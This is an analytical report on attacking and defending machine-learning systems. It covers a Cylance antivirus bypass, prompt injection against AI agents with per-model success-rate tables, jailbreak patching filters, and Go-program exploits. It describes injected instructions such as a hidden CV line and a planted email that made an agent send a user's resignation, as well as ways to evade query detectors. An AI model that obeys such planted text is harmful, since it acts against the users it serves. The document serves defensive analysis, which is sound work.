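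Coded wording makes the problem worse because many code words have innocent uses. If a platform bans an ordinary word that one group has adopted, it removes everyone else's posts containing that word, and the group can switch to another word. Hash matching has a similar limit because it identifies a video but not the reason for posting it. Rosen acknowledged that some people had shared the Christchurch video to condemn the violence. Facebook still banned the video, including short segments in news reports, and did not state in either of its updates how many lawful posts it removed by mistake.

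Attackers can also try to silence people by getting their harmless posts removed. *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (2026) describes tests in which language models judged posts correctly, then received made-up feedback that appeared to come from a human reviewer. The feedback could persuade them to reverse their verdicts on both hateful and harmless posts. A platform that makes its moderator quicker to accept complaints could therefore catch more hate speech but also make it easier for harassers to get their targets' posts removed.

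## Malware detectors and AI agents that read hostile text

A malware author can alter a program in any way that leaves its behaviour intact, and the changes don't have to look natural because the victim never reads the code. Disguised spam and coded posts allow less freedom, because the spam still has to sell something and the post has to make sense to its readers.

Attackers can also practise in private, because vendors sell antivirus software to anyone and much of it runs on the customer's own computer.

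### One addition that disguised most malicious files

The antivirus product CylancePROTECT used a neural network to judge files instead of a list of known malware. It measured about 7,000 features of a program and combined them into a score from −1,000 (most malicious) to +1,000 (most harmless).

The product had done well in an ordinary test. IT Security Guru (2018) reports that SE Labs, which tests security products, ran a May 2015 version without updates or an internet connection to see how it handled newer threats. That version blocked advanced threats and raised no false alarms.

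In July 2019, the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber published *Cylance, I Kill You!*, which describes how its researchers examined their own copy of Cylance's malware detector and found harmless material that made malicious files look safe when added to them. They first added it to a well-known hacking tool, and the tool's score rose from −852 to 999. It then worked on all ten programs in a published list of the most common malware of May 2019. In a larger test, 88.54% of 384 malicious files, or about 340, got past the detector.

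The model gave too much weight to features typical of certain legitimate software, and anyone could add those features to a malicious program without changing what it did. Spammers exploited a similar weakness by adding innocent words to their advertisements, because spam filters counted those words as evidence that a message was legitimate.

Skylight's researchers said they were not AI experts, but they had long experience of getting files past antivirus products. Each of their earlier disguises had taken time and skill and worked for only one file. The new one worked on almost any file, so all the effort went into the first search. According to *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a notice from the CERT Coordination Center, an American centre that tracks software flaws, even unskilled attackers could use the new disguise.

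### How far the fix went

Skylight did not warn the company before publishing (Loeb, 2019, *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*). BlackBerry Cylance (2019) had fixed the version of the model on its own servers within three days, and promised an update for customers' computers in the next few days. It denied that the bypass was universal, saying it defeated only one of the product's anti-malware components, and only in certain circumstances.

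The two sides also disagreed about the success rate. The CERT Coordination Center cites a reported rate of about 85% and 50% in Cylance's internal tests. The difference matters little to an attacker with several malicious programs, because even at 50%, at least one of the first two will usually get past the detector. The center considered the effort low at either rate.

BlackBerry Cylance added checks for tampering with the features, adjusted the model to detect when a few features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. It then asked SE Labs to test the updated product. In September 2019, BlackBerry Cylance reported that SE Labs had altered common malware with Skylight's techniques and some others, and that the product had caught every altered file.

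This shows that the fix worked against the methods SE Labs tried. The CERT Coordination Center had expected the patch to stop Skylight's particular addition and make similar ones harder to find, but thought the remaining features would "almost certainly" still let attackers fool the detector. It based this view on how easily researchers had fooled neural networks in other fields, such as face recognition, and acknowledged knowing of no public evidence on whether the structure of files makes deception harder.

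The fix did not reach every product at once. On 7 September, more than seven weeks after the disclosure, Skylight wrote that its method still worked on the home edition. It had not been able to check the business edition.

The company could respond within three days only because Skylight published its findings. A criminal group would have kept them secret, and the exploit would have kept working until somebody noticed malware that the detector had missed. Neither Skylight nor the CERT Coordination Center reported any criminal use of the method, so this is a demonstration of what attackers could have done.

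### Why an AI agent can mistake text for instructions

Many companies now give language models access to email, web browsers and files so that the models can act as agents for users. These agents have to read text written by strangers. In a prompt injection attack, that text contains instructions the user did not give, and the agent follows them.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a language model whether a candidate's CV meets a job's requirements. The candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. The recruiter meant the CV as data, but the model may treat that line as an instruction.

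SQL injection is an older attack that looks similar. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. If a programmer builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, the visitor can type a command of their own. Programmers can prevent this completely by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never interprets the text as a command.

Language models have no equivalent separation between instructions and data. A model receives both as one sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next token from all of them. Developers can mark which parts are data and train the model to give priority to its instructions, which makes the right behaviour more likely but does not guarantee it. Some developers also provide a separate field for instructions, called a system prompt. Simon Willison, a software developer and one of the people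 who coined the term "prompt injection", wrote in a later update to *You can’t solve AI security problems with more AI* (2022) that system prompts had not proved fully reliable either.

An attacker can hijack an agent without having access to it, by putting hostile text where the agent will read it. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), about the company's web browser with a built-in agent, lists emails, attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums and ordinary web pages as places where an agent might encounter such text. If an attacker publishes one page that hijacks 1% of the agents that read it, and 10,000 agents do, the attacker controls about 100 agents. Limits on attempts per account don't help, because each agent has read only one hostile page.

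The 100 hijacked agents may also be similar, for example in the task they were given. A text that fails on most tasks may work nearly every time an agent is asked to summarise a page, which exposes everyone who uses the agent for that task.

### Success rates by number of attempts

A single-attempt success rate is a suitable measure when each agent reads a planted text only once. But an attacker who can keep emailing the same agent gets many tries. Recent safety reports from AI companies, called system cards, therefore sometimes give success rates for different numbers of attempts.

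The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the model's results on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. VentureBeat reports figures for Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's February 2026 system card. Schneier's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces a comparison of Anthropic's and rivals' models from the July 2026 system card, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* adds the figure for Opus 4.8.

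| Model | Test | Attacker's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, "very strong" attacks | 4.7% at 1 attempt, 33.6% at 10, 63% at 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no added safeguards | 0% at 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer, no added safeguards | 17.8% at 1, 78.6% at 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer, with safeguards | 57.1% at 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, general test | 5.5% at 15 |
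| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, general test | 2.0% at 15 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Gray Swan, general test | 16.5% at 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Gray Swan, general test | 3.1% at 1, 20.0% at 15 |

The single-attempt attack success rates look reassuring for several of these models, but the rates for repeated attempts look much less so. As with the jailbreaks, success rates still rise more slowly with repeated attempts than they would if every attack goal were equally hard. If they were, a 4.7% success rate per attempt against Opus 4.5 would give attackers a more than 99% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts, but the measured rate was 63%.

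Opus 4.6 was never hijacked in the coding test, but it was hijacked most of the time when it operated a computer through the screen, as a person would. A company can't assume that a model's score on one kind of work holds for another. The computer-use test may have been small, because its rates of 78.6% and 57.1% match 11 and 8 successes out of 14.

The 63% figure for Opus 4.5 and the 2% figure for Opus 5 can't be compared directly, because the numbers of attempts differ and the attacks may differ too. The clearest evidence of progress is the drop from 5.5% for Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, to 2.0% for Opus 5 in July. Anthropic also reports that no attack succeeded in 129 test scenarios when Opus 5 worked in a web browser. By the rule for tests without failures, the true rate could still be as high as 2.3% in similar scenarios, and a new kind of attack could succeed more often.

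Results also depend on whether attackers adapt to the defence. One of Anthropic's system cards separates the Gray Swan benchmark from tests with adaptive attackers, which cover coding, computer use and browsing. In one of the browsing tests, Anthropic gave an automated attacker 100 attempts in each environment and compared three sets of defences.

| Model | Model alone | With older safeguards | With improved safeguards |
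|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The improved safeguards cut the success rate by a factor of five to seven for every model, a larger reduction than any model achieved over another. These rates are shares of all attacks, not of the environments the attacker eventually broke into. If every attack had a 1.4% chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 76% of the time. The real figure is probably lower because some environments are harder to break into than others.

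OpenAI also tests its models with an automated attacker. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into the chat. When the instructions were hidden in content that agents processed, attacks succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against Sol and 2.94% against Luna, another model in the same family. In the comparison that Schneier reproduces, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 43.9% of the time against Luna and 20.0% against Sol. The two models rank in opposite orders on these two tests, so a buyer who saw only one test could easily pick the wrong model.

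### What public contests add

Contests let outsiders attack a model in ways its developer may not have thought of. The largest so far produced the transfer results described earlier. Gray Swan designed it with government institutes in the UK and the United States and several AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic (Dziemian, 2026). Participants could change their approach after each failure, and they successfully attacked all 13 models.

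Only 0.5% of attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded in the open contest, about a tenth of the single-attempt rate in Gray Swan's benchmark. The contest figure includes every attempt, however weak, while the benchmark used attacks already known to be strong. The best attacks can therefore succeed far more often than a low success rate in an open contest suggests.

In a smaller challenge, Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his personal AI assistant and try to make it reveal a secret. The assistant used Opus 4.6, with a short list of rules against revealing passwords or running commands because of something in an email. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and nobody succeeded. Willison (2026) took this as a sign that AI companies' training now makes such attacks much harder.

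He also warned that a more sophisticated attack might still get through. The average participant made only three attempts, so few people can have searched for long. If the 6,000 attempts were a random sample from one population, the success rate in that population would be below about 1 in 2,000, but a skilled attacker's attempts don't come from that population. Attacks hijacked the same model in most scenarios of the computer-use test.

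### Demonstrations and attacks in real use

All of these rates come from tests, as does the best-known example from OpenAI's account. In that example, a user asked an agent for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email made it send the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI's automated attacker found that attack, and the company used it to improve the agent. OpenAI's other example, an agent that forwards tax documents to a stranger, is hypothetical.

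Cases from real use have so far tended to be milder. In May 2023, Willison described in *Indirect Prompt Injection via YouTube Transcripts* the first planted text he had seen in the wild against a ChatGPT add-on. Somebody had put instructions at the end of a video's transcript, where a video-summarising add-on would read them. He did not report any damage. In January 2024, the delivery firm DPD switched off its customer-service chatbot after customers found they could make it swear. Willison (2025) quotes The Economist's judgement that this abuse was "annoying rather than costly".

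Part of the reason may be that agents with access to valuable accounts are new. Successful attacks may also go unnoticed. Users usually see only an agent's final answer, and attackers in Gray Swan's competition had to hide what they had done. A company that doesn't keep records of what its agents read and do could lose data this way without learning how.

### Whether stopping 99% of attacks is enough

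Willison has argued since 2022 that stopping 99% of prompt injections is not good enough. In *Prompt injection explained, with video, slides, and a transcript* (2023), he wrote that determined attackers will keep trying until they find the remaining 1%. He also doubts that a second AI model can catch the rest by checking the first one's inputs, since the hostile text can contain instructions for the checker too.

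Willison (2025) rejects the common reply that no security measure is perfect, because the standard defence against SQL injection is perfect if programmers apply it correctly, and a programmer who makes a mistake can fix it and be fully protected again. He is right about the defence, but developers were slow to adopt it. David C writes that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after people first described them, because few websites had taken precautions. A complete fix that most developers don't use can leave more people exposed than a partial fix built into every model.

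No one in this dispute claims that a complete fix for prompt injection exists. David C thinks there may never be one, and advises companies not to use a language model where they can't tolerate the remaining risk. He is wary of products that claim to stop the attacks and of filters that look for known phrases, because attackers can reword a text endlessly. OpenAI says prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

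OpenAI is more hopeful about making attacks rare and expensive. It trained a language model to write attacks, test them on a simulated agent and use the agent's reasoning to improve them before choosing one. Outsiders can't see that reasoning, so OpenAI hopes to find new kinds of attack first and train its agents against them. Anthropic combines better training with separate safeguards. Boris Cherny, who works there, called Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully" in a post that Willison (2026) quotes. Meta's safeguards, which VentureBeat describes, combine a program that looks for hostile text with one that checks whether the agent is still doing its task. Together they cut successful attacks from 17.6% to 1.75% on a public benchmark of 97 tasks.

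Miss rates multiply in this way only if the layers' mistakes are independent. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks independently, together they miss 1%. An attacker who searches for text that gets past both will succeed more often than that. The Meta figures come from a fixed benchmark, so they don't measure how often such a search succeeds.

Schneier thinks preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. Whether that is enough depends on what a hijacked agent can do and what each attempt costs. Suppose an email costs a thief a tenth of a cent to send and a hijacked mail agent is worth $100. By the break-even rule, the thief will keep trying unless fewer than 1 in 100,000 emails succeed. A defence that stops 99% of the emails still lets them succeed at 1,000 times the break-even rate.

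Even Opus 5's 2.0% rate would not deter this thief. If the benchmark's rate applied, sending 15 emails to each of 50 agents would hijack one agent on average and cost 75 cents. The thief would still have to turn access into money, which Herley found to be the main obstacle for password thieves. But that is much easier with an agent that can send payments or read password-reset emails.

Willison conceded in 2022 that a 95% effective defence may be enough for some applications that can do little harm, such as a chatbot whose odd answers only its user will see. In 2026, after nobody won the challenge, he said he still wouldn't deploy an agent where a successful injection could cause irreversible damage. David C reaches a similar conclusion, and wants designers to limit what an agent may do after it has read text from a stranger.

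## Defences that make an exploit harder to find or quicker to close

In the refund example, the cheat spends $200 on the search and takes $50,000, or 250 times as much. That ratio equals K × V × p ÷ c, and the shop deters the search by bringing the ratio below 1. Cutting p, K or V tenfold lowers it as much as making each try cost ten times more. But some of these quantities are much easier to change than others, and each change burdens honest customers in some way.

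### Fewer errors or a changing model (p)

Gilmer and colleagues want developers to reduce the error rate on ordinary inputs and the total volume of inputs that cause errors. Goodfellow replied in 2019 that neither reduction makes a fixed model safe from an attacker who keeps repeating one of its mistakes. Letting the model decline to answer doubtful inputs lowers its error rate, but doesn't make it safe from this attack unless it removes every error.

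The refund example shows when each side is right. The table compares the cheat's average profit if the shop closes the exploit after 1,000 refunds and after ten.

| Checker's error rate | Cost of the search | Profit at 1,000 refunds | Profit at ten refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $200 | $49,800 | $300 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $2,000 | $48,000 | −$1,500 |
| 1 in 1 million | $20,000 | $30,000 | −$19,500 |

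If the shop is slow to notice, a checker that is ten times as accurate reduces the cheat's profit by less than 4%. If it never notices, no error rate above zero would deter a patient cheat, as Goodfellow says. But if the shop reacts within ten refunds, the same improvement turns the profit into a loss. Accuracy also helps against people who don't search, since it would cut the careless cheats' takings from $100 a year to $10. It also matters where one success is enough, as with the propagandist's fake image, because K can't fall below 1.

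Reducing the volume of errors is harder to defend as a goal. Goodfellow's dissent mentions a well-known attack that calculates one altered copy of each picture, and most undefended models get that copy wrong. These copies take up no volume in the space of possible pictures, just as points take up no area on a sheet of paper. A developer could therefore greatly reduce the volume of errors without stopping this attack, which anyone can carry out.

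Training a model on attacked inputs makes it harder to fool, but the gain can be small. Eykholt and colleagues compared an ordinary CIFAR-10 model with one trained on attacked inputs. An attacker with full access to the model needed about 7 queries to find a failure in the ordinary model and 21 in the attack-trained one. For an attacker without access to the model's internals, the average rose only from 63 queries to 72, a difference within the margin of error. Every attack eventually succeeded. The training also lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 93% to 83%, so honest users would see more than twice as many mistakes.

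### What retraining did for Go programs

Go should be an easy place to fix a known weakness. Go programs are far stronger than people, the rules limit what an attacker can do, and a novice can quickly learn to defend against the ring attack that Wang and colleagues discovered. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* reports tests of three defences.

KataGo's developer had already tried training the program against the ring attack. From December 2022, a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, started from positions based on the attack. The retrained program stopped losing to the original opponent. The researchers then trained that opponent further against the new version, using 8% as much computing as the defence had used, and its win rate rose from 0% to 92% with a slight variant of the old strategy.

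Extra search helped KataGo but didn't make it safe. According to *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work by the research institute FAR.AI, a ring attack won 65% of games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 search visits per move and 27% at 65,536. Another opponent won 91% of games at 512 visits by exploiting a new weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. The developer added both attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024, but a further ring attack won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even at 65,536 visits.

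The researchers also ran nine rounds of training an attacker against the program and then retraining the program against that attacker. They devoted a larger share of the practice games to this training than KataGo's developer had, and accepted that the program might play ordinary games less well. The final program beat all the earlier attackers in most games. But the last attacker still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, and a separately trained one won 81% at 512 visits after using less than 5% of the computing spent on the program. The separate attacker won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, so the defence did increase the computing needed for a strong attack.

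For the third defence, the researchers replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. The new program lost 78% of games to a ring attack at 65,536 visits. This rules out the old network design as the cause, and the researchers suspect the cause is training programs only against themselves.

In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the program to resist them. Retraining can therefore close a known exploit with relatively little computing, but it did not stop attackers from finding the next one.

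### Making the search cost more (c)

Operators can limit how many inputs each person sends. Goodfellow points out that most legitimate users need few queries, whereas random search takes about 1/r queries, but he has no data on how well limits work. Eykholt and colleagues note that websites lock an account after several wrong passwords, yet many machine-learning services let people test as many inputs as they like. In three of the four real cases they review, the operator had offered this access by design.

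Limiting claims per account raises the cost of searching only if new accounts are expensive. Suppose the shop allows three claims per account and adds an identity check that costs a cheat $15 to get past. Each try then costs $5.02 and the search costs $50,200, slightly more than the exploit earns. If the check wrongly turns away 1% of genuine customers, a shop with 100,000 new customers a year loses 1,000 of them. People who make many purchases will also reach the limit.

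Attackers can respond by making accounts cheaper. The fraudster in Anthropic's report had programs that opened accounts and passed identity checks automatically. If such a program cut the price of an account to $1, the search would cost about $3,500 and pay well again. Limits also don't stop attackers from practising on a private copy. Eykholt and colleagues report that the criminals in the Chinese tax fraud fed generated faces directly into an app on a modified phone, apparently with no limit on attempts.

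Operators can also reveal less about each decision. The email security company Proofpoint attached its model's scores to the emails it scanned. Researchers sent it many emails, used the scores to train a copy of the model, and designed messages that could evade the original. Hiding the scores would have made this harder but not impossible. Kaspersky researchers trained a copy of their company's malware detector using only its yes-or-no answers, and the copy helped them find files the detector missed.

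Reasons for a rejection can be even more useful to an attacker than scores. Suppose a refund claim has four fields, each with ten plausible entries, and only one combination passes. If the rejection notice lists every wrong field, the attacker can correct all four at once and needs at most ten tries. If the notice says only "rejected", the attacker needs about 5,000 on average. But vague notices leave honest claimants guessing what they got wrong. The shop could give its reasons only by phone, which would slow down both attackers and honest claimants.

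Penalties increase what an attacker loses on each failed attempt. Sparrow told senators that deterrence depends on the chance of detection, the chance of conviction and the severity of the punishment. He said criminologists give less weight to severity because criminals like to believe they will never be sentenced. In the break-even calculation, doubling a fine has the same effect as doubling the chance of catching a cheat. If the criminologists are right, catching more cheats would deter more cheating than raising fines. But it would also mean investigating more honest people, and organised groups can shift the risk to others, as Gold Rush did by paying people to pose as company owners.

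### Refusing inputs the system has seen before (K)

To show that a model that keeps changing in use can resist repetition, Goodfellow describes a deliberately simple defence:

1. The system stores every input it receives.
2. It compares each new input with the stored ones.
3. If the input is new, the system classifies it as usual.
4. If the input is a repeat, the system declines to answer, and the operator treats it as suspicious.

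An attacker can still find a failing input, but it works only once. A new input has the usual chance r of causing an error and repeats are refused, so the error rate under attack is at most r on average. For the classifier with a 2% error rate, this means about 200 errors in 10,000 inputs, compared with 9,951 without the defence. The refund cheat would spend $200 on average to get one $50 refund.

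A system that can't decline to answer could answer repeated inputs at random. With 1,000 possible answers, an attacker would then get a particular one only 0.1% of the time. This would work very badly for the shop, because its checker has only two answers and would approve half of all repeated claims.

The defence also blocks honest users who repeat an input. When a company sends the same email to two people and each of them asks whether it is spam, the second gets no answer. Two customers may return the same model of kettle for the same fault, and a customer whose connection drops may submit a claim twice. Goodfellow thinks the share of honest inputs refused could be significant in some real applications, although it would usually be zero on standard image datasets.

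Attackers can get around exact matching by making a small change to the input, such as adding noise to a picture or altering the date on a claim. They can also collect failures in private. If the cheat gets a copy of the checker, tests ten million false claims on it and keeps the 1,000 or so that pass, he can submit each one to the shop once. The shop has no record of any of them, so it pays all $50,000. To prevent this, the live model would have to change unpredictably enough that the copy soon became useless. Goodfellow hopes for such a defence but doesn't have one, and he expects it to work only in combination with others, such as limits on queries and human checks of suspicious inputs.

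### Spotting near-copies and clusters

Operators can extend the defence to inputs that are similar but not identical. This can also expose an attacker who is still searching for an exploit, because attackers usually make a series of small changes to one input. Eykholt and colleagues tested three detectors that compared each query with the previous 50 and raised an alarm if it was too similar to one of them. To succeed, the attacker had to fool an image model before triggering an alarm.

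The detectors caught 51% to 83% of attacks on an ordinary model, and 76% to 94% on one trained on attacked images. Many of the undetected attackers had succeeded at the first step, before there was a similar query to compare. Attackers had fewer early successes against the hardened model, so a modest improvement in p made detection more effective.

Attackers can hide by sending unrelated, harmless pictures as filler between their probes. In one test, alarms stopped 93 of 100 attacks that used no filler and 75 of 100 that put 35 rounds of it between probes. With more filler, nearly every attack succeeded. But the attacker has to guess how long the detector's memory is, and filler costs money. If the refund cheat had to send 35 harmless claims with every false one, each try would cost 72 cents and the search $7,200.

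A gang can avoid this expense by sending each probe from a different account, unless the detector compares claims across all users. But comparing across users causes more false alarms. A shop that compares 100,000 claims a year with one another makes about five billion comparisons. Even if unrelated honest claims look alike only once in a million comparisons, there will be about 5,000 false matches.

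Looking for clusters instead of pairs reduces this problem. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for chatbot conversations at the Chinese security company Sangfor. The filter measures how far each conversation is from its ten nearest neighbours in the training data, groups the most unusual ones, and alerts staff only when a group has at least 30 members. This avoids many pointless alerts, but an attacker could stay below the limit with 29 refunds of $50 each and still collect $1,450 from a search that cost $200.

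### Patching from a few examples

Once someone notices an exploit, the operator has to stop both the original and its variations. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well this works for jailbreaks, using six kinds of attack on three chatbots. It assumed that the operator could recognise a successful attack afterwards.

For each kind of attack, the researchers took one successful example and had a language model write 1,000 imitations aimed at other harmful requests. They then trained a filter on these imitations and on harmless questions. The filter cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds more than 240-fold. It cut the success rate of variants it had not seen, such as requests in Morse code instead of another cipher, more than 15-fold. Averaged over both sets of attacks, the success rate was about 12% when the filter trained only on the original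 examples and 1.3% when it trained on all the imitations. Filters that looked for fixed text patterns also worked well on familiar attacks, but much less well on variants.

The best filter refused only slightly more harmless questions than before. This result may be too optimistic, because the researchers took those questions from the same collection they had used in training. They also prepared the variants in advance, so nobody searched for weaknesses in the patched filter. If the cheat's claim always passed before a patch and one variant in 15 passes now, the cheat can find a new one in about 15 tries, for 30 cents.

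A smaller experiment also suggests that a few examples can be enough to help detectors catch a new kind of attack. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) tests two detectors on attacks spread over several messages, each of which looks harmless. Both missed these attacks without training examples but improved dramatically after five to ten.

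Sangfor has used rapid patching in a commercial product since April 2026. Staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours. Language models then write about 4,000 harmful and harmless conversations that follow the same pattern, and the system retrains the filter, prioritising conversations the current version gets wrong. The process takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 when staff did it by hand. In two months, it dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language for which the models wrote poor examples.

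Retraining also made Sangfor's filter block fewer harmless conversations. The old filter blocked 67% of harmless role-play conversations, and an updated version blocked 1.7% while catching about as many harmful ones. For gambling, the share of harmful conversations caught rose from 43% to 99%, and the share of harmless ones blocked fell from 18% to 1.5%. Some of the researchers work for Sangfor, and the tests didn't include attackers who searched again after each update. In the moderation tests by Jian and colleagues, models retrained on real data did little better against an attacker who searched again.

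The 16 to 24 hours needed for a patch start only when staff have identified the threat. If the refund cheat sends ten claims an hour, another 240 refunds, worth $12,000, go through before a 24-hour patch is ready, and 900 go through before a 90-hour patch is. If the cheat sends all 1,000 claims in the first hour, both patches come too late. Peng and colleagues warn that fast patching may not be enough when a single success can do great harm.

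Frequent updates can also create new weaknesses. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on filters against jailbreaks, reports that bugs in the surrounding software led to effective jailbreaks, and that even a perfect filter fails if someone sets it up wrongly. It recommends that human testers attack the filter regularly, because developers who rely on machine-written tests can end up with a filter that fits only those tests. Sangfor has a person confirm threats, partly to stop attackers from corrupting the training data.

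### Random audits

Someone has to notice an exploit before it can be patched, and a successful false claim may look just like a true one. Sparrow therefore wants every insurance claim to face some chance of random review by a person, which he writes could be as low as 1% but must never be zero. The reviewer should check the claim with someone other than the claimant. He also wants a human fraud team that can choose categories of claims each day and suspend them before payment.

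If the shop checks a random 1% of approved refunds, the cheat will collect 99 on average before one is checked. That lowers K from 1,000 to 99 and the takings to $4,950, a reduction of 90%. At a rate of 5%, the cheat collects 19 refunds on average, worth $950. The shop would have to check one refund in five for audits alone to reduce the average takings to $200, the cost of the search.

These figures assume that the shop looks for similar claims after finding a bad one. If the reviewer rejects only the bad claims they catch, a cheat who sends 1,000 claims loses about ten refunds, or $500, and keeps the rest. Sparrow's proposal to freeze all claims from anyone who bills for a dead patient follows the same logic.

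Audits do not rely on the model to tell true claims from false ones, so they work even when a true claim and a false one contain identical information. Fraudsters can defeat audits that look only at paperwork by forging the records, as they did with Medicare. Checks with outsiders are harder to fool but slower, and they delay payment for the honest people selected. Sparrow estimates that insurers should spend 1% to 2% of their payments on controls, 10 to 20 times what they spent in 2009. For comparison, he says the credit card industry considers fraud losses of 0.1% of transactions acceptable.

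### Limiting what one success is worth (V)

A shop can cap the refunds its checker can approve and send larger claims to a clerk. A $5 cap would cut the exploit's value tenfold, but the cheat could respond by splitting each $50 claim into ten. The shop would also have to cap each customer's total, and the cheat would then need more accounts. Honest customers with expensive returns would have to wait for a clerk.

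Payments that a bank can reverse are worth less to a thief. Gilmer and colleagues discuss a proposed attack in which a subtly altered cheque makes a cash machine read a larger amount than the one written. A bank teller who looks at the image can see that the amounts differ, so the bank will reverse the payment sooner than it would for a traditional forgery that also fools the teller. The forgery may therefore be a better choice for the thief. Thieves can also get around reversals by using money mules.

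Delay gives the other defences time to work. If the shop holds refunds for three days, a patch that takes 24 hours can arrive before the shop pays any of the 1,000 claims a cheat sends in the first hour. But fast payment is one of the main reasons honest claimants like automated systems. Sparrow says fraud control would be easy if an insurer could slow everything down and check everything, and that the hard part is controlling fraud without doing so.

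The shop could instead delay only unusual claims. For example, a person could review any group of more than ten similar claims in a day. This limits K as well as the money at risk. A cheat who sent nine a day to avoid review would need 112 days to collect 1,000 refunds, and random audits would probably find one of them in that time. The rule would also delay honest customers after a product recall, when hundreds of people make similar claims at once.

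For AI agents, the equivalent of a cap is a limit on permissions. In the earlier example of a hijacked mail agent worth $100, the attacker breaks even if one email in 100,000 succeeds. If the agent can't make payments or open password-reset emails, a hijacking might be worth only $1, and one email in 1,000 would have to succeed. Users would then have to approve those actions themselves, which makes the agent less useful. An attacker could also write a request that looks reasonable enough for a busy user to approve.

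Suppose the shop combines three modest measures. It closes accounts after five rejected claims, which raises the cost of the search to $2,200, as in the earlier example. It audits 1% of approved refunds, which lowers K to 99, and it sends refunds above $20 to a clerk. The exploit now brings in $1,980 on average, so the search no longer pays, even though the checker is no more accurate. A cheat with a private copy of the checker would still profit, because the search would cost almost nothing.

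| Defence | Quantity changed | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on known attacks | p | Stopped KataGo's losses to the old opponent | New variants still won most games |
| Query limits and account checks | c | Argument and arithmetic only | Cheap accounts and private copies |
| Less informative rejections | Tries needed | Researchers copied a spam filter from its scores | Honest users can't correct mistakes |
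| Refusing repeated inputs | K | Goodfellow's calculation | Small changes, or failures collected in private |
| Detecting similar queries | c and K | Caught 51 to 94 of every 100 image attacks | Filler queries and multiple accounts |
| Rapid patching | K | 240-fold reduction for known attacks, 15-fold for variants | Starts only after someone notices |
| Random audits | K | Sparrow's experience; 1% cuts K from 1,000 to 99 in the example | Forged records, if nobody checks with outsiders |
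| Caps, delays and narrow permissions | V | Argument and arithmetic only | Attackers split claims; honest users wait |
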